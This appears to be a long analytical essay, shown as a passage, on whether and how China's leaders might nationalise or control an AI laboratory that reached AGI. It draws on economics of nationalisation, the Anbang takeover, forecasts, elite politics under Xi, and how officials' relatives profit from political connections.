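This argument may rely too heavily on powers that work better for stopping a company than for running one. The state took more than a year to settle its dispute with Didi, and it could take that long because Didi's app did not improve in the meantime. With AGI, officials might need to decide within days which problems it should work on, who could use it and how to protect its weights from foreign spies.

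Owning the shares would not solve this problem either. A state that owned DeepSeek would still depend on DeepSeek's researchers to tell it what a model could do. To direct the day-to-day work, officials would need technically competent people inside the laboratory and control of its computers. They could insist on both while the founder kept his shares. Ownership would add a claim on the profits and a legal title that did not depend on the founder's cooperation. The weakness of existing powers is therefore a better argument for functional nationalisation than for buying or seizing the company.

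### Talent and speed

A takeover would harm the state's own interests if it drove away good people or slowed them down. Some of the best evidence comes from venture capital, where fund managers raise money from investors and use it to buy stakes in young companies. In China, many of those investors are state bodies. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) tested how these managers felt about taking the state's money in *Investing with the Government*.

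They ran the experiment in 2019 with Zero2IPO, which provides data and services to the industry. The survey covered 688 leading fund managers, who together accounted for nearly $1 trillion, and had a response rate of 43 percent. Each manager rated 20 profiles of hypothetical investors on how much the manager wanted to work with the investor and how likely the investor was to want to work with the manager. The managers knew the profiles were not real, but they had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use the ratings to introduce them to real investors with the features they preferred.

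The researchers randomly varied each profile's features, such as the investor's headquarters, available funds and government ties. If managers rated profiles with government ties lower, the ties were therefore the cause, not another trait that state investors tend to share.

On average, managers disliked investors with government ties. Managers of the best-performing private funds disliked them most, and the dislike was stronger in new technology industries than in state-dominated ones. Managers objected most to central government agencies but were neutral or slightly positive about local governments, which can offer permits and tax breaks. Managers whose firms were partly state-owned did not mind government investors. In follow-up surveys, managers' main complaint was political interference in investment decisions.

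This pattern counts against taking over an AI company, because a takeover would put a central government agency in charge of one of the best private firms in a new technology industry. But AI researchers may not react as fund managers do, and people who dislike an investor may not resign. Many funds take state money anyway, since state bodies were majority owners of about half of the investors in the market between 2015 and 2019. DeepSeek also took state money, on terms that gave most of its state investors no vote, which fits the finding that managers object to interference more than to the money itself.

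Fang, Lerner and Wu (2017), in *Intellectual Property Rights Protection, Ownership, and Innovation*, found that Chinese state enterprises innovated more after privatisation, especially in cities that protected intellectual property well. Wei, Xie and Zhang (2017), in *From "Made in China" to "Innovated in China"*, found that private firms got more patents from their research spending than state enterprises did, although state enterprises received more subsidies. Governments do not choose at random which companies to privatise, so some of the increase in innovation after privatisation may have had other causes. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in AI, where laboratories tend to publish their best ideas or keep them secret.

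In June 2021 the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie, who led the project, had also co-founded Zhipu. Five years later, the leading Chinese models come from Zhipu and its private rivals rather than the academy.

### Two Bombs, One Satellite

China's weapons programmes are the obvious objection to this evidence. The country was poor and had just been through a famine when it tested an atomic bomb in October 1964. It tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967 and put a satellite into orbit in April 1970. The state ran the whole effort, known as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", and recruited scientists who had trained in the United States and Europe. ChinaTalk notes that the work was highly secret at first and that some of the researchers could not speak about it publicly for decades.

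The programmes show that very difficult research can succeed under state control and secrecy. But there was no private bomb industry to disrupt, and the state was the only customer. The scientists also had help from Soviet advisers until 1960, and they knew a bomb would work because the United States had exploded one in 1945. A Chinese laboratory that was ahead of the Americans in developing AGI would have no proven design to follow.

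China's state-owned aircraft maker has had a harder time in a market with established competitors. It began work on the C919 airliner in 2008, and the plane made its first commercial flight in 2023, with engines from a Franco-American company. State enterprises did better in high-speed rail, where they adopted foreign designs and built the world's largest network within a few years. State companies seem to do best when the goal is clear and the technology is already known.

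A government can also direct a secret programme without owning every company in it. The American chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project, under a government contract that paid its costs plus a fee of one dollar. China's leaders could make a similar arrangement with an AI company.

Timing may matter more than any of these precedents, because a takeover would become less risky and more valuable once a laboratory reached AGI. Before then, a laboratory depends on a few hundred researchers, and China could lose the lead if a takeover demoralised them. AGI could by definition do most of their work, so losing half of them would matter much less. Progress would then depend more on chips and electricity, which the state is good at supplying.

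Founders can foresee this as well, which would weaken their incentive to build AGI, as Grossman and Hart's theory implies. Taking over the first company to succeed would also warn every other laboratory in the country. The leaders might accept that if they needed only one AGI, but not if they were counting on several companies to compete.

### Mines, oil fields and models

Most research on nationalisation is about natural resources. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, described an "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a foreign mining company invests, it can take its money to another country, so the host government offers generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move the mine, and local people learn how to run it. The company loses bargaining power, and the government demands higher taxes, a share of the business or all of it.

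Companies lose bargaining power to host governments less reliably where technology keeps changing. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no built-in shift of power towards the host government like the one in mining. In industries with fast-changing technology, the company could even gain power over time, because the government still needed the company's next invention.

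Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, asked why governments seize oil companies even though private owners usually run them better. A government would seem to do best by leaving a company alone and taxing it more when prices rise. But the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer, so the company can trust a promise of moderate taxes only as long as the government has more to gain from keeping it than from breaking it.

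In simplified form, a government gains from seizure when

(1 − *t*) × *π* > *V*<sub>private</sub> − *V*<sub>state</sub>,

where *π* is the company's current profit and *t* is the share of it that the government already takes in tax. *V*<sub>private</sub> and *V*<sub>state</sub> are the present values of the government's future revenue under private and state management. The left side is what the government gains at once, and the right side is what it loses later through worse management.

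Suppose an oil field makes a profit of $10 billion in a year of high prices, the government takes 60 percent, and state management would cost the government $3 billion in future revenue. Seizing the field brings in another $4 billion immediately, which is more than the government would lose. If the price falls and the profit drops to $5 billion, seizure brings in only $2 billion, and the government does better to wait.

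The evidence fits the theory. An earlier version of the study, summarised on VoxEU, counted 73 nationalisations of foreign-owned oil companies between 1960 and 2002, most of them in the 1970s, when oil prices were very high. Governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was above its long-term trend and when political institutions put few constraints on the executive. Individual countries were also more likely to nationalise in periods when their institutions were weaker.

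China's leaders face very few constraints, and AGI would raise a company's value much as a price spike raises the value of an oil field. Both make seizure more likely. But an oil field cannot move, and it keeps its value when the engineers leave. An AI laboratory's staff can resign or do less work, and its best model may be out of date within months. Most of the laboratory's value lies in models it has yet to build, so state management could destroy much more of its value than of an oil field's. Before AGI, a laboratory is more like the manufacturers in Kobrin's study than a mine.

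An AGI company would resemble a mine more closely once its AGI could develop its own successors. The government would need the founders less, and *V*<sub>state</sub> would move closer to *V*<sub>private</sub>. Governments are tempted to seize oil assets when prices are high because high prices are usually temporary. If AGI stayed valuable for decades, however, the state could expect large tax revenues throughout and would have less reason to hurry. A short lead over the United States would give it more reason to hurry, because any military advantage might last only until an American company caught up.

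Both theories are about foreign companies, which can invest elsewhere next time and whose home governments can retaliate. Liang Wenfeng has no foreign government to defend him, and Manus's experience shows how hard it is for a Chinese AI company to leave. That makes a takeover easier but also less necessary, because officials can command a Chinese founder in ways that Venezuela could never command ExxonMobil.

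### The takeover of Anbang

Under Xi, China's leaders have taken over a large private company, the insurer Anbang. It sold investment products that promised high returns and used the money to buy companies and property abroad, including the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York. By 2017 it had assets of nearly 2 trillion yuan. The authorities detained its chairman, Wu Xiaohui, that June.

On 23 February 2018 the insurance regulator announced it would run Anbang for a year. The Insurance Law allows this when an insurer's conduct has seriously endangered its solvency. Officials from five financial agencies took over the functions of the board and the shareholders' meeting. The regulator said it would look for new private investors and that Anbang would remain a private company.

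In April a rescue fund financed by insurers and overseen by the regulator put 60.8 billion yuan into Anbang. In May a Shanghai court sentenced Wu to 18 years in prison for fraud and embezzlement. The regulator later extended its control for a second year and moved the healthier businesses into a new company, Dajia. The rescue fund owned 98.23 percent of Dajia, and two state enterprises owned the rest. The fund tried to sell its stake in 2021 but found no buyer.

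Officials therefore had full control of Anbang from the first day, and the state became its owner later, as a result of the rescue. The company did not stay private as promised, although the attempted sale suggests that the promise may have been sincere. Anbang also shows that China's leaders will nationalise a very large company when they think leaving it alone is riskier.

Regulators feared that Anbang would be unable to pay its policyholders, whereas an AGI developer would worry them by succeeding. Competent officials can also manage an insurer without its founder, because it consists largely of contracts and investments. The insurance regulator had a law written for such takeovers. No comparable law covers AI developers, though the constitution lets the state expropriate private property in the public interest if it pays compensation. Officials drafted the rules they needed during their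 review of Didi, so the lack of such a law would probably delay a takeover by weeks or months.

### Forecasts

The day after Xi's speech, ChinaTalk published forecasts that included three scenarios about GLM 6, an imaginary Zhipu model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. Such a model could fall well short of AGI.

In the first scenario, "let it rip", Zhipu publishes the weights of GLM 6 as usual. Within days, experts find that anyone with enough computers can use the model to discover unknown software flaws, and officials tighten the rules for later models. The second scenario is named after Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos so they could repair their software. Ministries and state enterprises get GLM 6 first, followed by trusted companies, and the public eventually receives a weakened version. The release takes months because no official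 wants to be responsible for the consequences.

In the "black box" scenario, the state keeps the full model for itself. Zhipu gets a lucrative contract, builds cyberweapons for the government and continues to sell weaker products. Other laboratories hand over computing power, and researchers on government projects give up their passports. Schneider calls this nationalisation, but Zhipu's shareholders keep their shares, so it is functional nationalisation at most.

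| Forecaster | Open release | Staged release | State keeps the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Schneider thinks Xi learned from the crackdown on technology companies that the state cannot produce such breakthroughs by itself. Ottinger similarly points out that the private laboratories have done well without the state's involvement. Irene Zhang supports her black-box scenario by citing China's history of secret strategic projects and how easily the state could hide a model among hundreds of ordinary data centres. She also argues that China could do without one company's model on the market, because several other laboratories will soon have something similar to sell.

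On average, the four colleagues judged that there was a 22.5 percent chance of the state keeping the model. The chance could be higher for AGI, which would be far more valuable to the state than a hacking tool. It could also be lower, because releasing AGI would bring far greater economic benefits, and a government that kept it secret would forgo most of them.

Events since July have favoured open release, though no Chinese model has clearly matched Mythos. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3. The model beat the newer Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software flaws, according to Zhou Li, but still lagged by months on hacking tests overall. October's draft export rules were also lenient towards open releases.

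Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after announcing the model. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Weakening the model gives officials less reason to step in, but it still scored far higher than Kimi K3, which got 33 percent, and anyone with enough computers can run it.

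In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Companies first have to share their findings. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by the fictional company DeepCent. The collective soon has almost half of China's computing power for AI, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to its huge, heavily guarded data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power station.

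In reality, during the summer of 2026 Xi praised open source, Moonshot published Kimi K3, and DeepSeek sold a tiny stake to a state fund. The laboratories still compete for staff and customers, and no central collective exists. *AI 2027* was close on one point, putting DeepCent about six months behind the leading American company, within the range of estimates of the actual lag.

The missed date does not settle what would happen after a Chinese breakthrough, because no Chinese company has yet taken the lead. In the scenario, China's leader nationalises because the country is short of chips and falling behind, and hopes that pooling its resources will help it catch up. China was in roughly that position in 2026, and its leaders left the companies separate, which counts against the idea that lagging behind is enough to cause a takeover.

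## Who holds power when the state holds power

If the Chinese state kept an AGI model for itself, as in ChinaTalk's "black box" scenario, particular people would decide how to use it. Chinese voters cannot remove the Party from government, and Chinese judges work under Party supervision, so these people would not face the checks that competitive elections and independent courts provide in other countries. Outsiders would therefore learn little about who was in charge from knowing that AGI was under "national control".

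The state would control the model as an institution if the power belonged to offices and the rules for using it outlasted the officeholders. Under collective leadership, the Politburo or its Standing Committee would decide together and could outvote the general secretary. Hu Jintao, general secretary from 2002 to 2012, shared decisions with Standing Committee colleagues who largely ran their own fields. Under personalist rule, one leader controls appointments and policy, and everyone else stays in post only as long as he allows. Mao Zedong ruled this way in his last decade. Laws and organisation charts can look much the same in both cases, so a better test is whether senior officials can refuse the leader and keep their jobs.

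### How many supporters a ruler has to pay

In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues (2003) call the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power the winning coalition (*W*), and the larger group a ruler can draw them from the selectorate (*S*). In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the coalition may be nearly half of it. In a military government, the selectorate might be the officer corps and the coalition a handful of generals.

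Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on keeping supporters. Fifty supporters would get $20 million each, but 50,000 would get $20,000 each. The ruler could instead spend the billion on something that benefits everyone, such as clean water or honest courts, which each supporter might value at $30,000. The 50,000 would prefer the public good, while the fifty would rather have the cash. Rulers who depend on a few supporters therefore tend to reward them with private benefits, such as monopolies and lucrative posts, while rulers who depend on many tend to provide public goods.

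The ratio *W*/*S*, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, affects how much a ruler must give his supporters to keep them loyal. A challenger can promise those supporters a reward for changing sides, but once in power he can replace them with anyone else in the selectorate. If he chooses at random, each supporter has a *W*/*S* chance of a place in the new coalition.

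Take the coalition of fifty over ten years, and suppose a challenger would give away the whole billion in his first year. A supporter who stays loyal gets a payment *m* every year. One who defects gets $20 million at once, and then *m* in each of the other nine years with probability *W*/*S*. The ruler keeps the supporter's loyalty if

*m* ≥ 20 / (10 − 9 × *W*/*S*), in millions of dollars.

Loyalty costs a ruler least when a few insiders know that thousands of others could replace them. With a selectorate of 50,000, *W*/*S* is 0.001 and each supporter costs about $2 million a year, so the ruler spends $100 million in total and keeps $900 million. With a selectorate of 100, the ratio is 0.5, each supporter costs about $3.6 million and the total rises to $182 million.

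These numbers are hard to determine for China. On paper, the roughly 200 full members of the Party's Central Committee elect the general secretary, so a bare majority of them would be the coalition and *W*/*S* would be about 0.5. In practice, senior leaders have settled the result before the committee votes. If the selectorate is instead the whole Party, with some 100 million members, the ratio is about one in a million. By the formula above, a supporter would cost nearly twice as much in the first case as in the second, and the theory does not specify which case applies. For reasons like these, Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, doubt that the theory explains much about differences between autocracies.

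The statistical evidence is also disputed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues measured coalition size with an index built mostly from data that other researchers use to measure democracy. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) argued that the original tests credited coalition size with effects that might come from democracy in general, and that many of the results disappeared after controlling for democracy properly. The theory's proponents accepted the statistical criticism and ran new tests, in which coalition size still predicted public goods and private benefits.

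China does not fit the theory neatly. Its rulers answer to very few people, yet they have paid for high-speed railways across the country and extended basic health insurance to almost everyone. One explanation is that public goods make the economy grow, which leaves rulers with more revenue to distribute. Leaders who depend on a small coalition might spread AGI widely for the same reason. The theory better explains why they would keep control of the proceeds.

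### What allies can see and threaten

Even a ruler with a small coalition has to worry about the people in it. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders, such as ministers and army officers, removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

The allies have as much to fear from the ruler as he does from them, because he would like to take their share of power. No court can enforce a bargain between the ruler and his allies, so the allies' only real way to punish him for breaking it is to rebel. The threat of rebellion restrains him only if the allies would notice a power grab and would have a good chance of defeating him.

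Suppose an unopposed power grab by a ruler would leave his allies with 60 percent of what they have. A successful rebellion would let them keep everything, but they would lose it all if it failed. If they are sure the grab has happened, they will rebel when their chance of winning is above 60 percent. If they think it is only 50 percent likely to have happened, doing nothing would leave them with 80 percent on average (half of 100 plus half of 60), so they will rebel only if their chance of winning is above 80 percent. A ruler who can hide his moves can therefore take more. Each success also strengthens him for the next attempt, until his allies can no longer threaten him at all. Svolik calls a regime at this point an established autocracy.

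Regular meetings, fixed terms and retirement ages help a ruler's allies because they make it easy to see when he breaks the rules. China's leaders adopted such rules after Mao, and for a time the top post was insecure. Deng Xiaoping and other Party elders forced out one general secretary in 1987 and another in 1989. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two. Xi's colleagues could see what he was doing, but they were either unwilling or no longer able to stop him.

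In *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, Patel interviewed the political scientist Victor Shih in 2025 about how decision-making had changed under Xi. Shih, who keeps a large biographical database of the Chinese elite, said that when the Standing Committee made the main decisions, its members were formally equal. They debated, and sometimes overruled the general secretary. Xi moved most decisions into "leading small groups", committees that bring together the ministries concerned with one subject. The other members are mostly vice-premiers, ministers and provincial governors, who rank below him. At most one other member has similar standing, and that person would not dare to disagree.

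In Shih's account, an official gives Xi a briefing book of policy options before each meeting, and the option Xi chooses effectively becomes law. Politburo members once had some freedom in their own fields but now risk a purge if Xi sees them stalling. The arrangement also puts a heavy burden on Xi, who spends most of his working days in meetings on subjects he may know only from an adviser's notes. The officials who write the options could therefore have considerable influence over a technical decision, such as what to do with an AGI model.

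### The purge of the military commission

Generals are the allies best equipped to remove a ruler. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had seven members in late 2022, including Xi as chairman. Li Shangfu, the defence minister, lost his seat in 2023. Miao Hua, who ran the military's political department and so had a large say in promotions, had lost his by June 2025. That October the Party expelled He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen.

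In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. Their removal from the state commission on 28 August left it with two active members, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). In October the Central Committee promoted one of the two, Zhang Shengmin, to the Politburo. He also helps to oversee discipline in the armed forces, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

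Several of the men had been close to Xi. According to Shih, Xi cultivated officers while a local official in Fujian province in the late 1980s and early 1990s, even building a dormitory for them, and later promoted some to senior commands. He Weidong and Miao both rose through the army group based in Fujian. Zhang Youxia's father had served with Xi's father in the civil war.

According to the official account in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators found that the two men had formed self-serving cliques, been disloyal to the Party and taken huge bribes in return for promotions. Corruption may well have been part of the reason for the expulsions, since the sale of promotions has long been a problem in China's armed forces. But officers who wanted to restrain a leader would have to organise among themselves, and the leader would call them a clique.

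Xi may have carried out the purge because he feared a challenge, or because he had become strong enough to remove men whose standing did not depend on him. Both could be true, but the lack of visible resistance favours the second explanation. The formal bodies also did little to restrain him. The commission's own disciplinary staff investigated the two generals, and the commission expelled them from the military before the Politburo approved the reports. The Central Committee then confirmed the result, and there is no sign that it or the Politburo considered refusing.

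### Loyal or competent

A ruler who has removed his rivals must choose their replacements. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) explains that he might avoid the most competent candidates because they are better at telling when he is vulnerable.

Suppose the ruler is vulnerable a fifth of the time. A minister gains 10 by betraying him when he is vulnerable and loses 5 by betraying him at any other time. A minister who cannot tell when the ruler is vulnerable would get 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 on average from betrayal, so he stays loyal. A more able minister, who can tell, waits until the ruler is vulnerable and gains 10. The ruler can pay the able minister more to stay loyal or settle for a less able one, and the less secure he is, the more attractive the less able minister becomes.

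Shih thinks this happens in China. He told Patel that some senior officials have performed badly yet kept Xi's trust, perhaps because weak officials depend on him entirely. His example was He Lifeng, the vice-premier responsible for finance, who as an official in Tianjin oversaw the construction of a vast business district where many offices are still empty. Shih's book *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) traces the practice to Mao, who in his last years relied on officials too inexperienced or too compromised by their past to threaten him.

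Other appointments fit less well. In September 2026 the State Council made Yu Xiaohui a vice-minister of industry (Xinhua, *China's State Council appoints, removes officials*, 2026). Yu had run the ministry's main research institute for telecoms and AI, so this looks like a promotion for expertise. But expertise does not protect officials from removal. Shih named Ma Xingrui, then Party secretary of Xinjiang, as one of the Politburo's well-trained engineers. In June 2026 the authorities removed Ma, six generals and a senior financial regulator from the legislature (Phoebe Zhang, *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive*, 2026).

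Xi will face the choice again before the 2027 Party congress, where he is widely expected to take a fourth term. CNA's *中共21大換屆 紐時：蔡奇扮演習近平人事安排要角* (2026), citing The New York Times, describes his problem as finding loyal younger officials without loosening his grip on power. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, is expected to play a large part in choosing them.

AGI would make the trade-off harder. The official who best understood what a model could do would also be best placed to use it against the leader, or to mislead him about it. If Xi gave the job to someone less able, he would depend more on what the company told him.

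### Who holds the AI posts

Ding Xuexiang is the most senior official with a clear responsibility for AI research. He sits on the Standing Committee and is executive vice-premier, the most senior of the premier's deputies. Shih found his rise hard to explain. Ding trained in metallurgy and spent most of his career in Shanghai, where he worked directly under Xi for only one year. He moved to Xi's personal office in 2013 and later took charge of it. Shih guessed that Ding had supplied Xi with information about other leaders in Shanghai, where the former president Jiang Zemin had his power base. Shih nevertheless rated Ding among the Politburo members best suited to oversee AI, because Ding knew how private companies and foreign trade worked.

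Shih also said that Xi chaired the Party's cyberspace commission and that Ding ran its office, but this was out of date. *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology* (Zheng, 2024) reported that Cai Qi had taken over the cyberspace commission from Xi, while Ding led the new science commission. Zhuang Rongwen runs the cyberspace commission's office, the CAC. He still held the post on 1 December 2026, when he published *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* in the Party journal *Qiushi*.

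The table follows the map of the bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, which Matt Sheehan wrote after the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi. The entry on military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces, comes from an Asia Society guide.

| Body | Leader | Who runs its daily work | Main power over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
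| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Cai Qi | Zhuang Rongwen, through the CAC | Registration and testing of models |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Ding Xuexiang | Yin Hejun, the science minister | Research strategy and funding |
| Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission | Xi Jinping | He Lifeng | Economic policy and large investments |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Zheng Shanjie, a protégé of He Lifeng | Its own departments | Computing power, the AI+ plan and coordination between ministries |
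| Commission for military-civil fusion | Xi Jinping | A deputy of ministerial rank, in an office headed by the executive vice-premier (now Ding) | Technology with military uses |
| Central Military Commission | Xi Jinping | Zhang Shengmin, the only other member | Military use |

Xi therefore does not chair every body that deals with AI. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society told Zheng that Xi's willingness to delegate suggested he felt more secure than in his first two terms. Cai and Ding owe their positions to Xi, and he can take their commissions back, so this delegation differs from collective leadership. The Cairo Review describes Cai as Xi's most trusted lieutenant.

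The division between the two men also affects who could stop an AI system. At Davos in January 2025 Ding said, in Shih's paraphrase, that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing where the brakes were. Shih took this to mean that the Party wants to be able to shut AI down if somebody uses it to seize power, and that it fears rivals inside the Party as well as enemies abroad. He expected the brakes to be people placed in every agency and company that used advanced AI. Ding's public remarks have since been blander. In October 2026 he spoke to foreign executives about the need to develop, apply and govern AI for the benefit of all humanity, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026).

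Shih was "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek could already shut down its AI. He had no direct evidence about DeepSeek, but inferred this from the large internet companies, which all have teams that can do so. His example of an emergency was a flood of banned religious material. Staff who watch for that could take a chatbot offline, but they might not notice a dangerous model that a laboratory used only for its own research. They would also belong to the internet control system, which answers to Cai, although it was Ding who gave the speech about brakes.

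Zhuang, the official who approves chatbots, writes in his *Qiushi* article that internet governance now extends from information to data, algorithms, large models and agents, and that regulators must manage companies' conduct as well as the content they carry. He quotes Xi's warning that a Party that fails the test of the internet will fail the test of long-term rule, so he sees AI as partly a matter of the Party's survival.

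### The case that power is spread out

Many China specialists would object that this account focuses too much on one man. The Party has some 100 million members and millions of local branches, and no leader can supervise more than a tiny part of what they do. Local governments account for about 85 percent of public spending. *Policy Making in China* (Lieberthal and Oksenberg, 1988) studied large energy projects and found that ministries and provinces of equal rank could not give one another orders. They had to bargain, and a project could stall for years if one of them refused to agree.

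AI policy shares some of these features. Ministries and agencies write almost all of the binding rules. Sheehan finds that the Party commissions above them give direction and approval but seldom deal with the details. The 2017 national AI plan drew on ministries, research institutes, local governments and private companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The NDRC has apparently had the job of coordinating AI policy since ChatGPT's release, but nobody has announced this, and Sheehan cannot tell how well the arrangement works.

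Bureaucratic bargaining matters most on questions that the top leader leaves alone. In 2024, for example, several agencies competed for control of a proposed AI safety institute, which China wanted so that it would not be left out of an international network of such bodies. The result was a loose association of existing organisations, which is reportedly under the NDRC and may have no powers of its own. Xi could presumably have settled the matter quickly if he had cared who ran the institute.

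Agencies also gain and lose influence for reasons that have little to do with Xi's preferences. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought the CAC might lose its lead as regulation moved beyond its speciality, online content. The NDRC has gained influence, but the CAC has kept its lead on binding rules by taking on new subjects. Its standards bodies now work on cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of human control.

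In reply to the fiscal argument, Shih says that the provinces spend the money but no longer control it. Since a 1994 reform, the central government has collected the most valuable taxes and returned part of the money, often on condition that the provinces do what it wants. Land sales gave local governments an independent income until the property market collapsed. Party membership gives even less independence, because ordinary members have no real vote on who leads them.

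The objection is right about routine government, where thousands of officials decide how AI policy works in practice and can delay or distort an order from above. But being able to delay an order is a much weaker power than being able to refuse it, and the top leaders would be paying attention to a question as important as AGI.

### Who would have to agree

China has published no procedure for withholding an AGI model, so we can only infer who would decide from the powers officials already have. Stopping a model would take very few people. Zhuang's agency, the CAC, could refuse to register a chatbot, and Cai could tell it to. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the commerce ministry would learn of the release from the export registration. The ministry has no formal veto over the release, but a phone call from the ministry, the CAC or the police would probably be enough to stop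 it.

Some officials would want the model released. The NDRC has adoption targets to meet, and the developer's home province would want the tax revenue and prestige. They could appeal to He Lifeng, Ding or the premier, Li Qiang. But Li, Ding and Cai all sit on the Standing Committee, where none of them can give the others orders. A serious dispute between them would go to Xi. Any of several powerful people could therefore block a public release unless Xi overruled them.

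Using the model would involve more people. In the interview with Patel, Shih considered a case in which DeepSeek needed every AI chip Huawei could make, along with land and electricity for new data centres. Officials responsible for cybersecurity would then have to share power with those who control investment, which could justify a new leading group for AGI. Xi could also put Ding in charge of everything. Outsiders would probably hear of a new group eventually, though the Party kept Ding's leadership of the science commission quiet for more than a year.

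Xi would need almost nobody else's formal agreement to put advanced AI to military use, because the Central Military Commission now consists of him and one general. The practical obstacles are larger. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories have been deeply involved in military work. The armed forces would need engineers with security clearance, secure computers and officers who understood the model, and the purge has removed many experienced commanders. The ministry of state security may be better prepared, since it already takes part in testing for software vulnerabilities, according to Sheehan.

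A leader would need very few people's consent to do any of this, but he would need hundreds of people to cooperate. Researchers would have to adapt the model, technicians have to keep the data centres running, and officials have to act on its output. Any of them could work slowly, leak information or make a copy, at least until the model could do their jobs. The leader's need for their cooperation would limit what he could do with AGI, but it wouldn't give them a say in what he used it for.

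The chain also depends on Xi's health. He is 73 and has named no successor. If he died or fell seriously ill, Cai would still control the internet regulator and Ding the research funds, but neither commands troops. Zhang Shengmin would be the only remaining member of the military commission. Several people could then claim to act for the state, and whoever physically held the weights and computers might have more control over the AI than anyone with a formal title.

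## How political connections turn into private wealth

Elite capture is the use of public power or state assets for the private benefit of officials, their relatives or their allies. It differs from political control, since a leader can dictate a company's decisions without taking any of its profits, and a leader's nephew can own a valuable stake without having any say in the business.

Political connections and private wealth often go together, because a ruler who depends on a few supporters has reason to let them grow rich. In a 2012 investigation, David Barboza of The New York Times found that some people in China defended the business careers of leaders' relatives by arguing that the families' profits had kept the elite supporting market reforms.

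### How the money is made

An official's relatives can usually get rich without stealing. Barboza found no Chinese law that barred them from investing, even if the official was among the most senior in the country.

The simplest opportunity comes shortly before a company lists on a stock exchange. Until then the company sets its share price in private and chooses who may buy, and the price often jumps once the public can buy shares. In 2010 New Horizon Capital, a private-equity firm that Premier Wen Jiabao's son had co-founded, bought 9 percent of a drug company two months before its Hong Kong listing. The exchange ruled that the purchase came too late and made New Horizon return the stake, but the firm still earned $46.5 million.

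Officials also control things that businesses need, such as land and licences. Wen's wife, Zhang Beili, managed the national gem-testing centre, where diamond sellers had to buy certificates, while her relatives owned shares in diamond companies. State banks can lend on easy terms to a business owned by an official's relative. Entrepreneurs may also give a well-connected partner shares in return for protection from investigators or rivals. A nominee, who holds shares on someone else's behalf, can hide any of these arrangements.

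| Method | Source of the gain | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought before a listing | A private price below the later public one | The listing prospectus and earlier share registers |
| Discounted land | A price below that of similar plots nearby | The land ministry's database of sales |
| Licences | A permit that competitors cannot get | The regulator's decisions, compared with the share register |
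| State loans | Cheap credit, or credit that nobody else would give | Bank loan files, which rarely become public outside a trial |
| Nominee holdings | Secrecy, which protects the other gains | Identity-card numbers in company filings, or leaked documents |
| Protection | Safety from investigators or rivals | Usually only a court verdict after one side has fallen |

Researchers have good statistics on land sales because the government publishes them, but almost none on protection. Offshore companies are nearly as hard to study. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2016) found three that had belonged to Xi's brother-in-law, Deng Jiagui, only because someone leaked more than 11 million documents from a Panamanian law firm.

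### The investigations of 2012

Barboza worked from Chinese corporate and regulatory records for 1992 to 2012. He used identity-card numbers to match shareholders to Wen's relatives, who were sometimes five companies removed from the business they partly owned. He concluded that the relatives had controlled assets worth at least $2.7 billion. None of the holdings was in Wen's name. Relatives whom the Party's disclosure rules did not cover, such as his mother and brother, held 80 percent of the total.

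Most of the money came from the insurer Ping An. In 1999 the company was close to insolvency, and regulators planned to break it up. Its chairman appealed in writing to Wen, then the vice-premier overseeing the financial regulators, and also met Wen's wife. In April 2002 Ping An received permission to stay intact. That December Taihong, a company Wen's relatives would soon control, bought about 3 percent of Ping An from state-owned shareholders for $65 million.

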